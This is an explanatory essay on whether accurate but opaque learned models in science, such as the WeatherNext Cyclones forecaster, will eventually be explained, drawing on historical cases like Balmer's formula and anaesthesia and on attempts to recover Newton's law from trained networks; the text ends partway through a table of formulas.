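# Accurate but unexplained: whether opaque learned models in science are here to stay

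## What it means for an accurate model to be unexplained

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from data. People choose its general form, and a computer then adjusts many numbers inside it until the outputs fit recorded examples. Scientists use such models to forecast weather, work out the shapes of proteins and predict the properties of materials. King notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that the models often predict accurately without the explicit theories that science has traditionally favoured. A learned model is opaque if nobody can trace its predictions to reasons a person can follow. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether science's dependence on opaque models will last or is a stage that comes before explanation.

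WeatherNext Cyclones, which forecasts tropical storms, is one such model. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind extent are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In October 2026, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. WeatherNext Cyclones predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, and the storm came ashore there, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

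One storm proves little, and the main puzzle is how WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts storm strength. A storm's strength depends on processes close to its core, which physics-based models need fine grids to simulate. The American model HAFS uses a grid spacing of 2 km around the storm, according to the peer-review file of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the *Nature* paper on WeatherNext Cyclones. WeatherNext Cyclones works from data at a spacing of 28 km, which blurs the core and understates the winds. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues at the European weather centre ECMWF, 2026) reports that AI weather models persistently tend to forecast storms too weak. WeatherNext Cyclones largely avoids this error. Google DeepMind calls how it does so at that resolution "an open research question", and has published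 the model so that others can help to find out.

The developers trained the model jointly on global weather and on records of fewer than 5,000 historical storms. When they left out the storm records, the errors grew, so they know the records matter, but they cannot say how the model uses them.

### Inside a neural network

WeatherNext Cyclones is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. The basic unit multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing any negative result with zero. If a unit has weights 0.5 and −0.2 and constant 0.1, inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.2, which the rule turns into 0.

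The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and after training they stay the same for every input. The results, 0.5 and 0 here, are activations, which the network computes anew for each input. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the activations of the previous one.

The real network differs mainly in scale. Alet, Andersson and colleagues list its inputs in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*: temperature, humidity, wind and a few other quantities, at the surface and at 13 levels of the atmosphere, for about a million points around the globe. Each snapshot contains more than 80 million numbers, and the network takes two, six hours apart. It predicts the weather six hours later and the position, strength and size of any cyclone. Running the network 60 times, with the predicted weather fed into the next run, produces a 15-day forecast. The full system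 has four such networks, each with about 180 million parameters.

A training program, not a person, sets those parameters. They start out random. The program runs the network on past weather, measures the error, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that error, and shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this 400,000 times in the first of six training stages.

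The measure of error comes from an earlier paper on the same design, by Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. For each quantity at each place the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and the program compares them with the true value y:

penalty = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Suppose the wind turned out to be 60 knots. Forecasts of 50 and 54 get a penalty of 8 − 2 = 6, while forecasts of 50 and 66 get none, because the truth lies between them. Over many cases, the penalty is lowest when the spread of the forecasts matches the real uncertainty. The formula contains no law of motion or heat, although physics-based software helped prepare the weather records.

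The formula also scores each place separately, so it does not directly reward a weather map for being coherent as a whole. The maps are coherent anyway, apart from minor flaws. When a referee questioned the developers about this, they called the result surprising and said that fully investigating the reason was outside the scope of their paper.

Because the parameters are public, anyone can repeat every multiplication behind a forecast, but doing so explains very little. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, point out that such models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities, and far too many weights for anyone to inspect. No single parameter stands for sea temperature, for example. The developers also started their four networks from different random numbers and ended up with four different lists of parameters, each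 of which supplies about a quarter of the forecasts. Since four different lists can serve the same purpose, reciting one of them does little to explain how the model makes its forecasts.

### Prediction, explanation and understanding

A prediction is a claim about what an observation will show, and it can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong or absent. An explanation shows why an outcome occurs by identifying what it depends on and in which direction the dependence runs. A person has understanding when they grasp an explanation well enough to work out what would happen if something changed.

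Two stock examples from philosophy, both used in *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026), show the difference between prediction and explanation. In one, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. One can correctly calculate either length from the other, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length, not the other way round. The example was a problem for an influential theory by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, which held that explaining an event meant deducing it from general laws and initial conditions.

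The other example is the barometer. A falling reading is a good sign of a coming storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm, because both depend on air pressure.

Posner and colleagues prefer to explain a phenomenon by its mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and how they interact to produce the phenomenon. They acknowledge that philosophers have not settled on one theory of explanation.

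An accurate but unexplained model is epistemically opaque. Under Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, which Buijsman and Durán quote, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". A model can therefore be opaque to a forecaster but clear to its developer, or opaque in 2026 but clear ten years later. The word "all" is harder to accept, because it makes a model that is nine-tenths explained as opaque as one that nobody has ever examined. According to Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, the philosopher Hajo Greif treats opacity as a matter of degree, which fits WeatherNext Cyclones better.

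### The model question and the world question

An accurate model can leave two things unexplained: how the model computes its output (the model question) and how the phenomenon itself comes about (the world question). Boge and colleagues find that AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not explain how proteins fold, and that its own functioning also needs explaining.

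Explaining what a model computes may not explain what it predicts. Suppose engineers train a network to warn of storms from barometer readings. They find that it subtracts the current reading from the one three hours earlier and issues a warning if the drop exceeds 4 hectopascals. When they alter the activation that carries the difference, the warnings change as expected. Their account is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the network computes, and it completely answers the model question. But it does not explain why the pressure fell or why storms form, and jamming the barometer's needle would stop the warnings without stopping the storm.

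A model can also be unexplained when the phenomenon it predicts is well understood. How a network predicts the lengths of shadows could remain unknown for years, even though any student who knows trigonometry can explain those lengths.

Posner and colleagues object more generally that interpreting a model is not interpreting the world, but an answer to one question can still help with the other. Both questions are open for WeatherNext Cyclones. We don't know which patterns in the coarse data the network uses, or why coarse data holds enough information about winds near the core. If someone found the patterns, meteorologists would know where to look for an explanation, which they would then have to check against real storms or detailed simulations.

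Florian Boge's own contribution to the special issue describes a further obstacle, which is that a network may rely on a property that scientists have no concept for yet. He calls such networks "doubly opaque" because people can see neither how they work nor what they have learned. A network could then make a real discovery that its users cannot recognise.

### Ways of explaining a model

Attempts to answer the model question fall into a few families.

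- Researchers can build a model to be readable from the start, for example by restricting it to a short formula or a handful of rules.
- Attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a prediction.
- Probing and dictionary methods search the activations for meaningful quantities, either with a simple formula that tests for one known quantity (a linear probe) or with a second network that breaks activations down into items from a large learned dictionary (a sparse autoencoder).
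- Intervention means changing activations during a run and watching what happens to the output.
- Distillation replaces a trained model, or a piece of one, with a compact formula that behaves the same way, often found by an automated search called symbolic regression.

Apart from building readable models, most methods for explaining a model are post-hoc, meaning they produce an account of it after training. That account may be wrong about the model, so somebody has to test it. A readable model doesn't need this test because it is its own explanation. But even a readable model may not explain why the thing it predicts happens. For example, the rule that a falling barometer means a storm is coming fits on one line, but it doesn't explain what causes storms.

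Posner and colleagues doubt that analysing models after training can advance science much. Ordinary training rewards accurate output but doesn't constrain how a network organises what it has learned, so there may be no mechanism inside to find. They want training itself to push models towards reusable mechanisms. The question is partly empirical, since a single well-tested mechanism recovered from an ordinary network would count against the stronger form of their claim.

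### Testing whether the condition lasts

Whether opaque models are "lasting" or "passing" is too vague to check without a standard for when a model counts as explained. A reasonable standard is that a person can use a written account of the model to predict its outputs on new cases and the effects of interventions. Explained phenomena need to be counted separately, as those for which an account has survived experiment or observation.

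With a standard in place, researchers could take the models in use today and count how many meet it within five or ten years. WeatherNext Cyclones would be a reasonable one to include, since its parameters are public and its developers have said what puzzles them. But researchers will naturally work on famous models and on those that look tractable, so a string of successes could be weak evidence about the rest.

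The backlog of unexplained models grows in any year when more opaque models arrive than researchers explain. Suppose a field begins with 100 unexplained models and gains 40 a year. The table uses invented numbers to show the backlog under two assumptions about how many models researchers explain each year, both starting at 25.

| Years passed | New models so far | Explained, steady pace | Backlog | Explained, pace rising 10% a year | Backlog |
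|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 125 | 175 | 153 | 147 |
| 10 | 400 | 250 | 250 | 398 | 102 |

At the steady pace, researchers explain 250 models in ten years, but the backlog still grows to two and a half times its original size. If they always take the oldest model first, every model is eventually explained, though the wait lengthens from four years to ten. Optimism about individual models and pessimism about the backlog would therefore both be justified. At the rising pace, the backlog peaks after five years and then shrinks, so the outlook depends largely on whether explanation speeds up faster than the supply of models.

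An actual count of unexplained models would be messier. Models drop out of use without anyone having explained them. The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones also retrained it with an extra year of data for each season they tested, so its parameters changed each time. If an explanation carries over from one version to the next, it takes many models off the count at once. Otherwise, researchers have to start again each year.

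The remaining test is whether scientists stop asking for explanations. Boge and colleagues raise the possibility that the aim of science could shift to "mere" prediction. In the same special issue, Sanja Srećković, Andrea Berber and Nenad Filipović expect research to split into one kind devoted to prediction and another that keeps looking for explanations. Weather forecasters still want explanations. In Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can’t Replace Humans—Yet*, the meteorologist Aaron Kennedy wants to be able to find out why a model went wrong. Forecasters could do that after Hurricane Sandy, when they compared two physics-based models and traced the better forecast to a better representation of the storm's spin. His colleague Matt Lanza considers the opacity of AI models a problem only "to a point".

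One anonymous referee of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* worried that the paper's success might make cyclone forecasting look like a solved problem and discourage further research in tropical meteorology. The developers replied that it remains a "challenging and fertile field for AI research". In the second round of review, the referee objected that this reply missed the concern, because much of tropical meteorology does not rely on AI.

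## Earlier cases of prediction before explanation

Scientists relied on predictions they could not explain long before machine learning. The best-known example is Kepler's rules for the planets' orbits, which Newton later derived from a law of gravity. Other cases suggest how long an unexplained success can last and what ends it.

### A formula for hydrogen

Glowing hydrogen gives off visible light at only a few sharp wavelengths. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, looked for a pattern in four of them, which Anders Ångström had measured very exactly. He noticed that they were almost exactly 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of a single number, 364.56 nanometres. The fractions look unrelated until one rewrites 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32. Then the top numbers are 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each bottom number is 4 less than the one above it:

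λ = 364.56 × m² / (m² − 4), for m = 3, 4, 5, 6 and so on

For m = 3, the wavelength λ is 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.208 nanometres. Ångström had measured 656.210.

Someone who tries enough fractions can fit four numbers, so the next line was a better test. For m = 7 the formula gives 396.965 nanometres, and Balmer writes in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* that he knew of no such line. A colleague then told him that other observers had already measured it, along with several more in the ultraviolet. Five extra lines agreed with the formula to within 0.1%.

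Nobody could say why. According to ChemTeam's *The Balmer Formula*, the result at first caused only puzzlement. In 1890 Johannes Rydberg rewrote it in a more general form, where R is a constant and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers:

1/λ = R (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

With n₁ = 2, this is Balmer's formula. Balmer had guessed at a different extension, in which the 4 becomes n² and 364.56 stays fixed. Both versions fit the lines in Balmer's table equally well, but they give different wavelengths outside the known series. For the first line with n = 3, Balmer's gives 833 nanometres and Rydberg's gives about 1,875, which is where the line is. Without knowing why the formula worked, Balmer had little basis for choosing how to extend it.

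Niels Bohr explained Balmer's pattern in 1913. In his model, the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, proportional to −1/n² for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the electron drops to a lower level, the atom emits the lost energy as light, and 1/λ is proportional to that energy. A drop from level m to level 2 therefore gives 1/λ in proportion to 1/2² − 1/m², as Balmer had found. Bohr could calculate R from the electron's mass and charge and other known constants, instead of fitting it to the spectrum. He could also predict that the constant would be four times as large for helium that has lost one electron, because its nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's.

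The explanation came 28 years after Balmer's formula. Balmer did not live to see it; he died in 1898, according to the Linda Hall Library. Physicists dropped Bohr's orbits in the 1920s but kept the energy levels.

### Aspirin

Aspirin took longer to explain. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, improved the method of making it in 1897, and by 1899 it was a commercial success, according to Chemistry World. Doctors could predict that it would relieve pain and reduce fever, but they couldn't explain how. In 1971 John Vane showed that it inhibits the formation of prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that control several processes in the body, according to the Nobel Foundation's *John R. Vane*.

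In 1971, 72 years after aspirin went on sale, Vane found that it blocks the production of prostaglandins. This explanation could not have come much sooner, because physiologists discovered prostaglandins only in the 1930s. The date of the explanation also depends on how much detail one wants, since researchers did not show atom by atom how the molecule blocks this process until the 1990s.

### General anaesthesia

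Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about how they work. The drugs have little in common chemically. They include xenon, a gas of single atoms, ether, chloroform and the far more complicated barbiturates. Around 1900 Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton independently found that they could predict a drug's strength from how well it dissolves in olive oil compared with water. The better it dissolves in oil relative to water, the less of it an animal needs.

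The ratio of the two concentrations, oil to water, is the partition coefficient, P. If C is the concentration in water that anaesthetizes half the animals, the Meyer-Overton correlation amounts to

C × P ≈ constant

*Single-Molecule and Super-Resolution Diffusion Quantification Unveils Reversible Enhancement of Lipid-Membrane Diffusivity* (Jepson, Jin and colleagues, 2025) puts the constant at about 30 millimolar (a unit of concentration) for cell membranes, which are made largely of fatty molecules called lipids. Chloroform works at about 1 millimolar in water, so by the rule it should be about 30 times as concentrated in the membrane as in the water. Ether works at about 15 millimolar, so it should be only twice as concentrated in the membrane. A new compound that is 300 times as concentrated in the membrane should work at 0.1 millimolar.

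Few rules in biology are this accurate. *A pressure-reversible cellular mechanism of general anesthetics* cites a correlation coefficient of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect straight line, and a 100,000-fold range in the drugs' potencies. If the drugs were evenly spaced over that range on a logarithmic scale, a coefficient that high would mean typical errors of about 30%.

The correlation suggested that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the membranes of nerve cells, where they might swell or loosen the membrane and so disturb the cell's signals. Dissolving doesn't require a molecule of any particular shape, which would explain why such different substances have the same effect. Experiments with pressure supported this idea. Chau (2010), in *New insights into the molecular mechanisms of general anaesthetics*, describes how Johnson and Flagler raised the pressure to 130 atmospheres in 1950 and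 reversed the anaesthetic effect of alcohol. In the 1970s Trudell and colleagues found that anaesthetics made the lipids in artificial membranes less orderly and that high pressure restored the order. But pressure also reverses the effects of some drugs that are not anaesthetics, and doesn't reverse the effects of some anaesthetics. Helium, which some experimenters used to raise the pressure, also excites animals by itself.

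The Meyer-Overton correlation implies only that anaesthetics act somewhere that resembles olive oil, which could be a lipid or an oily part of a protein (Ueda and Matsuki, 2000, *Centennial for the Meyer-Overton rule*).

Franks and Lieb (1984), in *Do general anaesthetics act by competitive binding to specific receptors?*, tested the protein alternative with luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. They measured how much of each anaesthetic halved the activity of the pure enzyme in solution, with no lipid present. The concentrations were essentially the same as those that anaesthetize animals, over a 100,000-fold range of potency, so the famous correlation could arise without a membrane. The drugs competed with luciferin, the molecule the enzyme acts on, for a place on the protein.

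A protein pocket also explains cases where the rule fails. In some families of chain-like molecules, potency rises with fat solubility as the chains get longer and then disappears, according to OpenAnesthesia's *Meyer-Overton Correlation*. *Mapping of general anaesthetic target sites* (Franks and Lieb, 1985) traced this cut-off to the pocket's limited size. Differences in potency between mirror-image molecules are even harder for the lipid theory to explain. Tadpoles stop righting themselves at 3.4 micromolar of one form of the drug etomidate but need 57 micromolar of its mirror image. Yet both forms affect lipid membranes identically, Chau reports.

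The 1984 experiments on a firefly enzyme removed the main argument for lipids as the target of anesthetics, but did not identify the target in the brain. A leading candidate since then has been the GABA-A receptor, a protein that quiets nerve cells by letting chloride into them. The best evidence comes from mice in which one building block of this receptor has been altered. They keep moving under the anesthetics etomidate and propofol and are harder to put to sleep with these drugs, according to *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors*.

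That is good evidence about two drugs, but it doesn't settle how anaesthetics work in general. Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, reviewed 310 laboratory studies and found that most anaesthetics affect many proteins at similar concentrations. Even propofol, often cited as a typical GABA drug, acts on two other proteins at lower concentrations. No single genetic change has made an animal immune to anaesthesia. Kale and colleagues conclude that each drug probably acts through its own set of targets, in which case there may be no single mechanism to find.

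Lipids also remain a possible explanation for anaesthesia. Franks had argued that clinical doses change membranes far too little to matter, as the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Professor Nicholas Franks FRS FMedSci* recounts. Jepson and colleagues tracked single molecules and found that chloroform at about the clinical dose made lipids drift 5% faster in artificial membranes and about 8% faster in living cells. It also made artificial membranes leak more chloride, which would dampen signals in a nerve cell. Two substances that do not anaesthetize had no substantial effect on the drift. There is still no evidence that changes this small are enough to make an animal unconscious. Pavel (2020), in *Studies on the mechanism of general anesthesia*, proposes that anaesthetics act through both lipids and proteins by breaking up clusters of lipids, which sets off a chain of reactions that opens a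 potassium channel. Jepson's team doubts that such clusters exist in natural membranes.

Anaesthesia is now partly explained, about 125 years after Meyer and Overton. The case is also a warning, because for much of that time an accurate rule supported an explanation that was at best incomplete.

### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for using answers now and explaining them later. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, adapts it from "technical debt", the engineers' term for hasty software fixes that make every later change harder. He accepts the use of unexplained answers, since it would be foolish to turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works. But he worries about how many such answers machine learning allows people to use. In a 2019 essay with the same title, Zittrain compared machine learning's answers to those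 of a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, "except they appear to be consistently right".

Zittrain considers a drift from basic science towards applied technology the most profound danger, but he also argues that such debts compound when systems interact. For example, if pharmacologists know how two drugs work, they may be able to foresee that the pair will be dangerous. If they don't, the danger is discovered only when someone tests the pair or when patients take both drugs. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Zittrain says that the number of tests must grow exponentially. This is true only if testers have to try combinations of every size, but even the pairs soon become too many to test.

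His example from computing is a used book about flies, which the biologist Michael Eisen found on Amazon in 2011 for more than $1.7 million. One seller kept its price at 99.83% of a second seller's, and the second kept its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by about 27% (0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.27). Starting from $100, they would pass $1.7 million in 41 rounds.

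The example supports only half of the claim. Both pricing rules were simple enough to fit on one line, so interaction alone caused the trouble. Eisen easily diagnosed it with a few days' prices and some arithmetic. Opacity would make that diagnosis harder. If a power company fed an opaque weather forecast into an opaque model of electricity demand and the result was absurd, its engineers would have no such simple rules to find.

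The debt metaphor also has a weakness. Borrowers normally know how much they owe and when it is due, but nobody knows how much work it would take to explain anaesthesia, or whether a single explanation exists. Surgeons have used anaesthesia without such an explanation for about 180 years, and their patients are much better off as a result.

### How far the precedents carry over

Hydrogen and aspirin are weak evidence that explanations eventually arrive, since people tell those stories because they ended well. Suppose scientists had 100 successful but unexplained rules a century ago and have since explained 30. If historians remember 80% of the explained rules and 10% of the rest, their books will contain 24 explained rules and 7 unexplained ones. A reader would conclude that 77% of such rules get explained, when the true figure is 30%.

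Those numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have made the real count. It would mean listing the unexplained predictors in use at some past date, without regard to how they turned out, and following all of them. The usual stories seem to omit failed attempts and cases that are still open. Before Balmer, many investigators tried to fit spectral lines to simple harmonic ratios, like those of musical notes, until Arthur Schuster showed in 1881 that the approach was inadequate, according to MacTutor. Those attempts are now remembered mainly as a prelude to Balmer's. In medicine, Zittrain cites the wakefulness drug modafinil, whose package leaflet lists its mechanism as unknown. Open cases also distort the average wait for an explanation, because nobody can yet count how much longer they will take.

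Balmer's formula also gave theorists an unusually clear target, since any theory of hydrogen had to yield it. It has one fitted constant and some whole numbers, which suggested that something in the atom comes in steps. Nobody can set out to derive the 180 million parameters of a WeatherNext Cyclones network from physics. Still, a short formula is neither sufficient nor necessary for an explanation. The Meyer-Overton correlation is as short as Balmer's formula, but it pointed researchers towards the wrong material, or at least not the only one. Vane explained how aspirin works without having a formula to start from.

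All of these old predictors were also fully readable. Anyone could see how Balmer got 656.208. People couldn't answer the world question, but the model question never came up for these rules, so the precedents are no guide to how long it takes to answer.

Researchers studying a learned model have an advantage that Balmer's contemporaries lacked. If they have the model's parameters, they can copy it exactly, run it on the same input as often as they like, record every activation, and change one and then restore it. Nobody can do that to a brain, and Kale and colleagues explain that if the anesthetic propofol blocks one protein by 20% and another by 8%, the smaller effect may still be the one that matters, and researchers don't know how either leads to unconsciousness. Proteins can also behave differently in living tissue than in a dish. With a network, a researcher could cancel two such effects,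 separately or together, on thousands of inputs in an afternoon.

That access is a good reason to expect faster progress than in the old cases, but only in explaining the model. Suppose somebody in 1950 had trained a network to predict the strength of anaesthetics from their chemical structure. The network might well have learned something close to fat solubility, which predicts strength well. Researchers could have found that quantity among the activations, altered it, watched the predictions change, and correctly concluded that they had explained the network. But they would only have rediscovered the Meyer-Overton correlation, and would have been just as tempted to mistake it for the mechanism. To get any further, they would still have needed the experiments on the firefly enzyme, tadpoles and mice.

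## Planetary orbits: accurate forecasts with and without the law of gravity

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at a point inside it called a focus. His rules gave accurate positions, but he could not explain the shape, and the rules applied to nothing except orbits. Isaac Newton supplied the explanation in 1687. Any two bodies attract each other with a force

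F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Elliptical orbits follow from this law, and so do the tides and the paths of cannonballs.

Physicists already know the right explanation for planetary orbits, so orbits are a good place to test methods for extracting explanations from learned models. A method that cannot find Newton's law in a network that predicts orbits well deserves little trust when applied to models of proteins or storms. Researchers have tried this on several kinds of network. They extracted Newton's law from one, nonsense from another, and Kepler's ellipses from a third.

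### A network with a place for forces

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a network on the motions of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms. NASA's Horizons system supplied positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals from January 1980 to January 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three for checking. Horizons calculates positions from a physical model fitted to observations, so the data were not raw telescope sightings.

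The model was a graph network, which treats a system as points joined by lines. Each body is a point, and each of the 465 pairs of bodies is a line. For every pair, the same small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one number for each body, and outputs three numbers. To predict a body's acceleration, the program adds up the outputs for all the pairs that include it and divides the total by that body's own number. Training adjusts the network's parameters and the bodies' numbers together until the predicted accelerations match those in the training data.

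Force divided by mass is acceleration, so the three outputs represent a force and each body's number represents its mass. The network was not given the masses, and its estimates of them were off by 9.1% on average. The mean squared relative error in the accelerations was about 0.2%, or a typical error of 4 or 5%, and the predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months.

### Searching for a formula

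The small network that computed the forces was still opaque, with thousands of parameters. Lemos and colleagues took it out of the larger model and searched for a short formula that gave the same outputs, a method called symbolic regression. They used PySR, a free program by team member Miles Cranmer.

PySR stores a formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips and operations where branches meet. For example, the formula x × x has three nodes, two for the x's and one for the multiplication sign.

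1. The program generates a population of short random formulas and measures how badly each one fits the data.
2. It draws a few formulas at random (15 by default) and nearly always picks the best of them as a parent.
3. It makes an altered copy of the parent. PySR's *API Reference* lists the possible mutations, which include adding or deleting a node, swapping one operation for another, replacing one variable with another and nudging a constant. Occasionally it splices two formulas together instead.
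4. It puts the copy into the population, tunes the constants from time to time, and repeats.
5. Throughout, it keeps a record of the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity.

Choosing from that record takes some care, since a longer formula can nearly always fit a little better. PySR therefore scores each formula by how much it reduces the error for each node it adds:

score = (ln of the simpler formula's error − ln of the longer formula's error) / nodes added

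A demonstration in PySR's *High-Performance Symbolic Regression in Python and Julia* uses 100 data points generated from y = 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5, along with three irrelevant variables. The search produced these candidates:

| Formula | Nodes | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.43 | 1 | 42.35 | – |
| x₀² | 3 | 3.44 | 1.256 |
| x₀² − 0.28 | 5 | 3.36 | 0.012 |
| x₀² + cos(x₃) | 6 | 1.37 | 0.898 |
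| x₀² + 2.46 cos(x₃) | 8 | 0.25 | 0.857 |
| x₀² + 2.538 (cos(x₃) − 0.197) | 10 | 0.00 | infinite |

Going from a constant to x₀² adds two nodes and cuts the error from 42.35 to 3.44. The logarithm of 42.35/3.44 is 2.51, and dividing that by the two added nodes gives the score of 1.256. Subtracting 0.28 also adds two nodes but barely reduces the error, so its score is close to zero. The last formula is the right one, because 2.538 × 0.197 is 0.5.

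Choosing a formula by score alone can favor one that is too simple. If the search had ended at eight nodes, x₀² would have had the highest score, even though its error was 14 times that of the best formula. To avoid this, PySR by default considers only formulas whose error is within 1.5 times the lowest.

For gravity, Lemos and colleagues gave PySR 500 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs and allowed it to add, subtract, multiply and divide. Of more than 100 million formulas it tried, the one with the highest score was

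**F** = −G M₁ M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r is its length. This is Newton's law. Dividing a displacement of length r by r³ leaves a force that falls off as 1/r².

Searching the orbital data directly for a formula would have been far slower. Training can calculate which way to shift each parameter of a network, but a search through formulas has to try out candidates. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the two-stage method and illustrated why it is faster with a hypothetical problem containing two unknown functions, each of which takes a billion attempts to find. A search for both at once has to consider a billion times a billion combinations. If a network has already learned the two functions as separate parts, two searches of a billion attempts are enough.

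### A copy better than the original

PySR fitted the formula to the network's outputs rather than to data on the planets, yet the formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did. The network had learned something close to the true law, plus small errors that varied from place to place. No short formula could reproduce those errors, so the search left them out.

Lemos and colleagues then replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again. The average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The worst estimates were for bodies that barely affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moon. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration (F/m₁ = G m₂/r²), so its orbit holds almost no information about its mass.

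The team had built several physical assumptions into the program and its training. The program divided the force on each body by that body's number to get its acceleration, which is Newton's second law. For each pair, it computed one force and gave the other body the exact opposite, which is Newton's third law. It also assumed that forces act between pairs and add up. The team randomly rotated the solar system during training, which taught the network that no direction in space is special. All that remained was to discover how the force depends on the masses and the distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have found the formula without such assumptions.

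Experiments by Cranmer and colleagues on simulated particles show how much such restrictions matter. In one, particles attracted each other in two dimensions by an inverse-square force, and the network could use 100 numbers to describe the interaction of each pair. Those numbers had almost no linear relationship to the true force, with an R² of 0.004, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is none. When the researchers allowed only two numbers per pair, R² rose to 0.993. Penalizing the network for using more numbers than necessary worked nearly as well, giving an R² of 0.990. In most of the simulations, the networks with this penalty also made the best predictions, so making the force readable did not reduce accuracy there.

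Getting from observations to Kepler's ellipse also takes assumptions. In *Celestial Machine Learning*, Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues (2023) used AI Feynman, another symbolic regression program, to find the orbit of Mars from its position in the sky in 1601 and 1602. They had it try coordinates centred on the Earth, the Sun and Mars, and ruled out exponentials and logarithms. Formulas resembling an ellipse turned up only in the Sun-centred version. Kepler had to arrive at the Sun-centred view before he could find his ellipse, but the program was given it as one of three options.

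### A forecaster without forces

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Some researchers hope that such models will learn to predict so many things so accurately that they pick up the underlying laws unaided, a step like the one from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, which reads a sequence of tokens (items from a fixed list) and predicts the next one.

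The team simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and wrote each system as a sequence of positions, for a total of 20 billion tokens. They turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The transformer had 109 million parameters and no built-in representation of force or mass.

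The model's predictions were extremely accurate on solar systems outside its training data, with an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the planet's last position.

To find out whether it had also picked up Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues looked at its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern a learner tends to settle on when the data allow several. After 2, 4, 8, one person may continue with 16, by doubling, and another with 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. The data don't decide between them, so the choice reveals something about the person. The team's inductive bias probe applies the same idea to a model:

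1. Take 100 points on simulated orbits and label each with a number calculated from its state, which in Newtonian mechanics consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The calculation is a weighted sum with random weights.
2. Train a copy of the transformer briefly on these 100 examples.
3. Record the numbers it predicts for other orbits.
4. Repeat with new weights and a fresh copy until there are 100 retrained models.
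5. Compare orbits in pairs. Two orbits in almost the same state have almost the same label whatever the weights, so a model that works from the state should give them similar numbers every time. Orbits in very different states should often get different numbers.

The team ran the same procedure on an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the state directly. The transformer did badly by comparison, often giving similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

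In a second test, the team retrained the transformer on about 9,000 simulated systems to predict the strength of the Sun's pull. They then ran PySR on its predictions for five separate samples, which they called galaxies. The true force law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

| Sample | Formula recovered from the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
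| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

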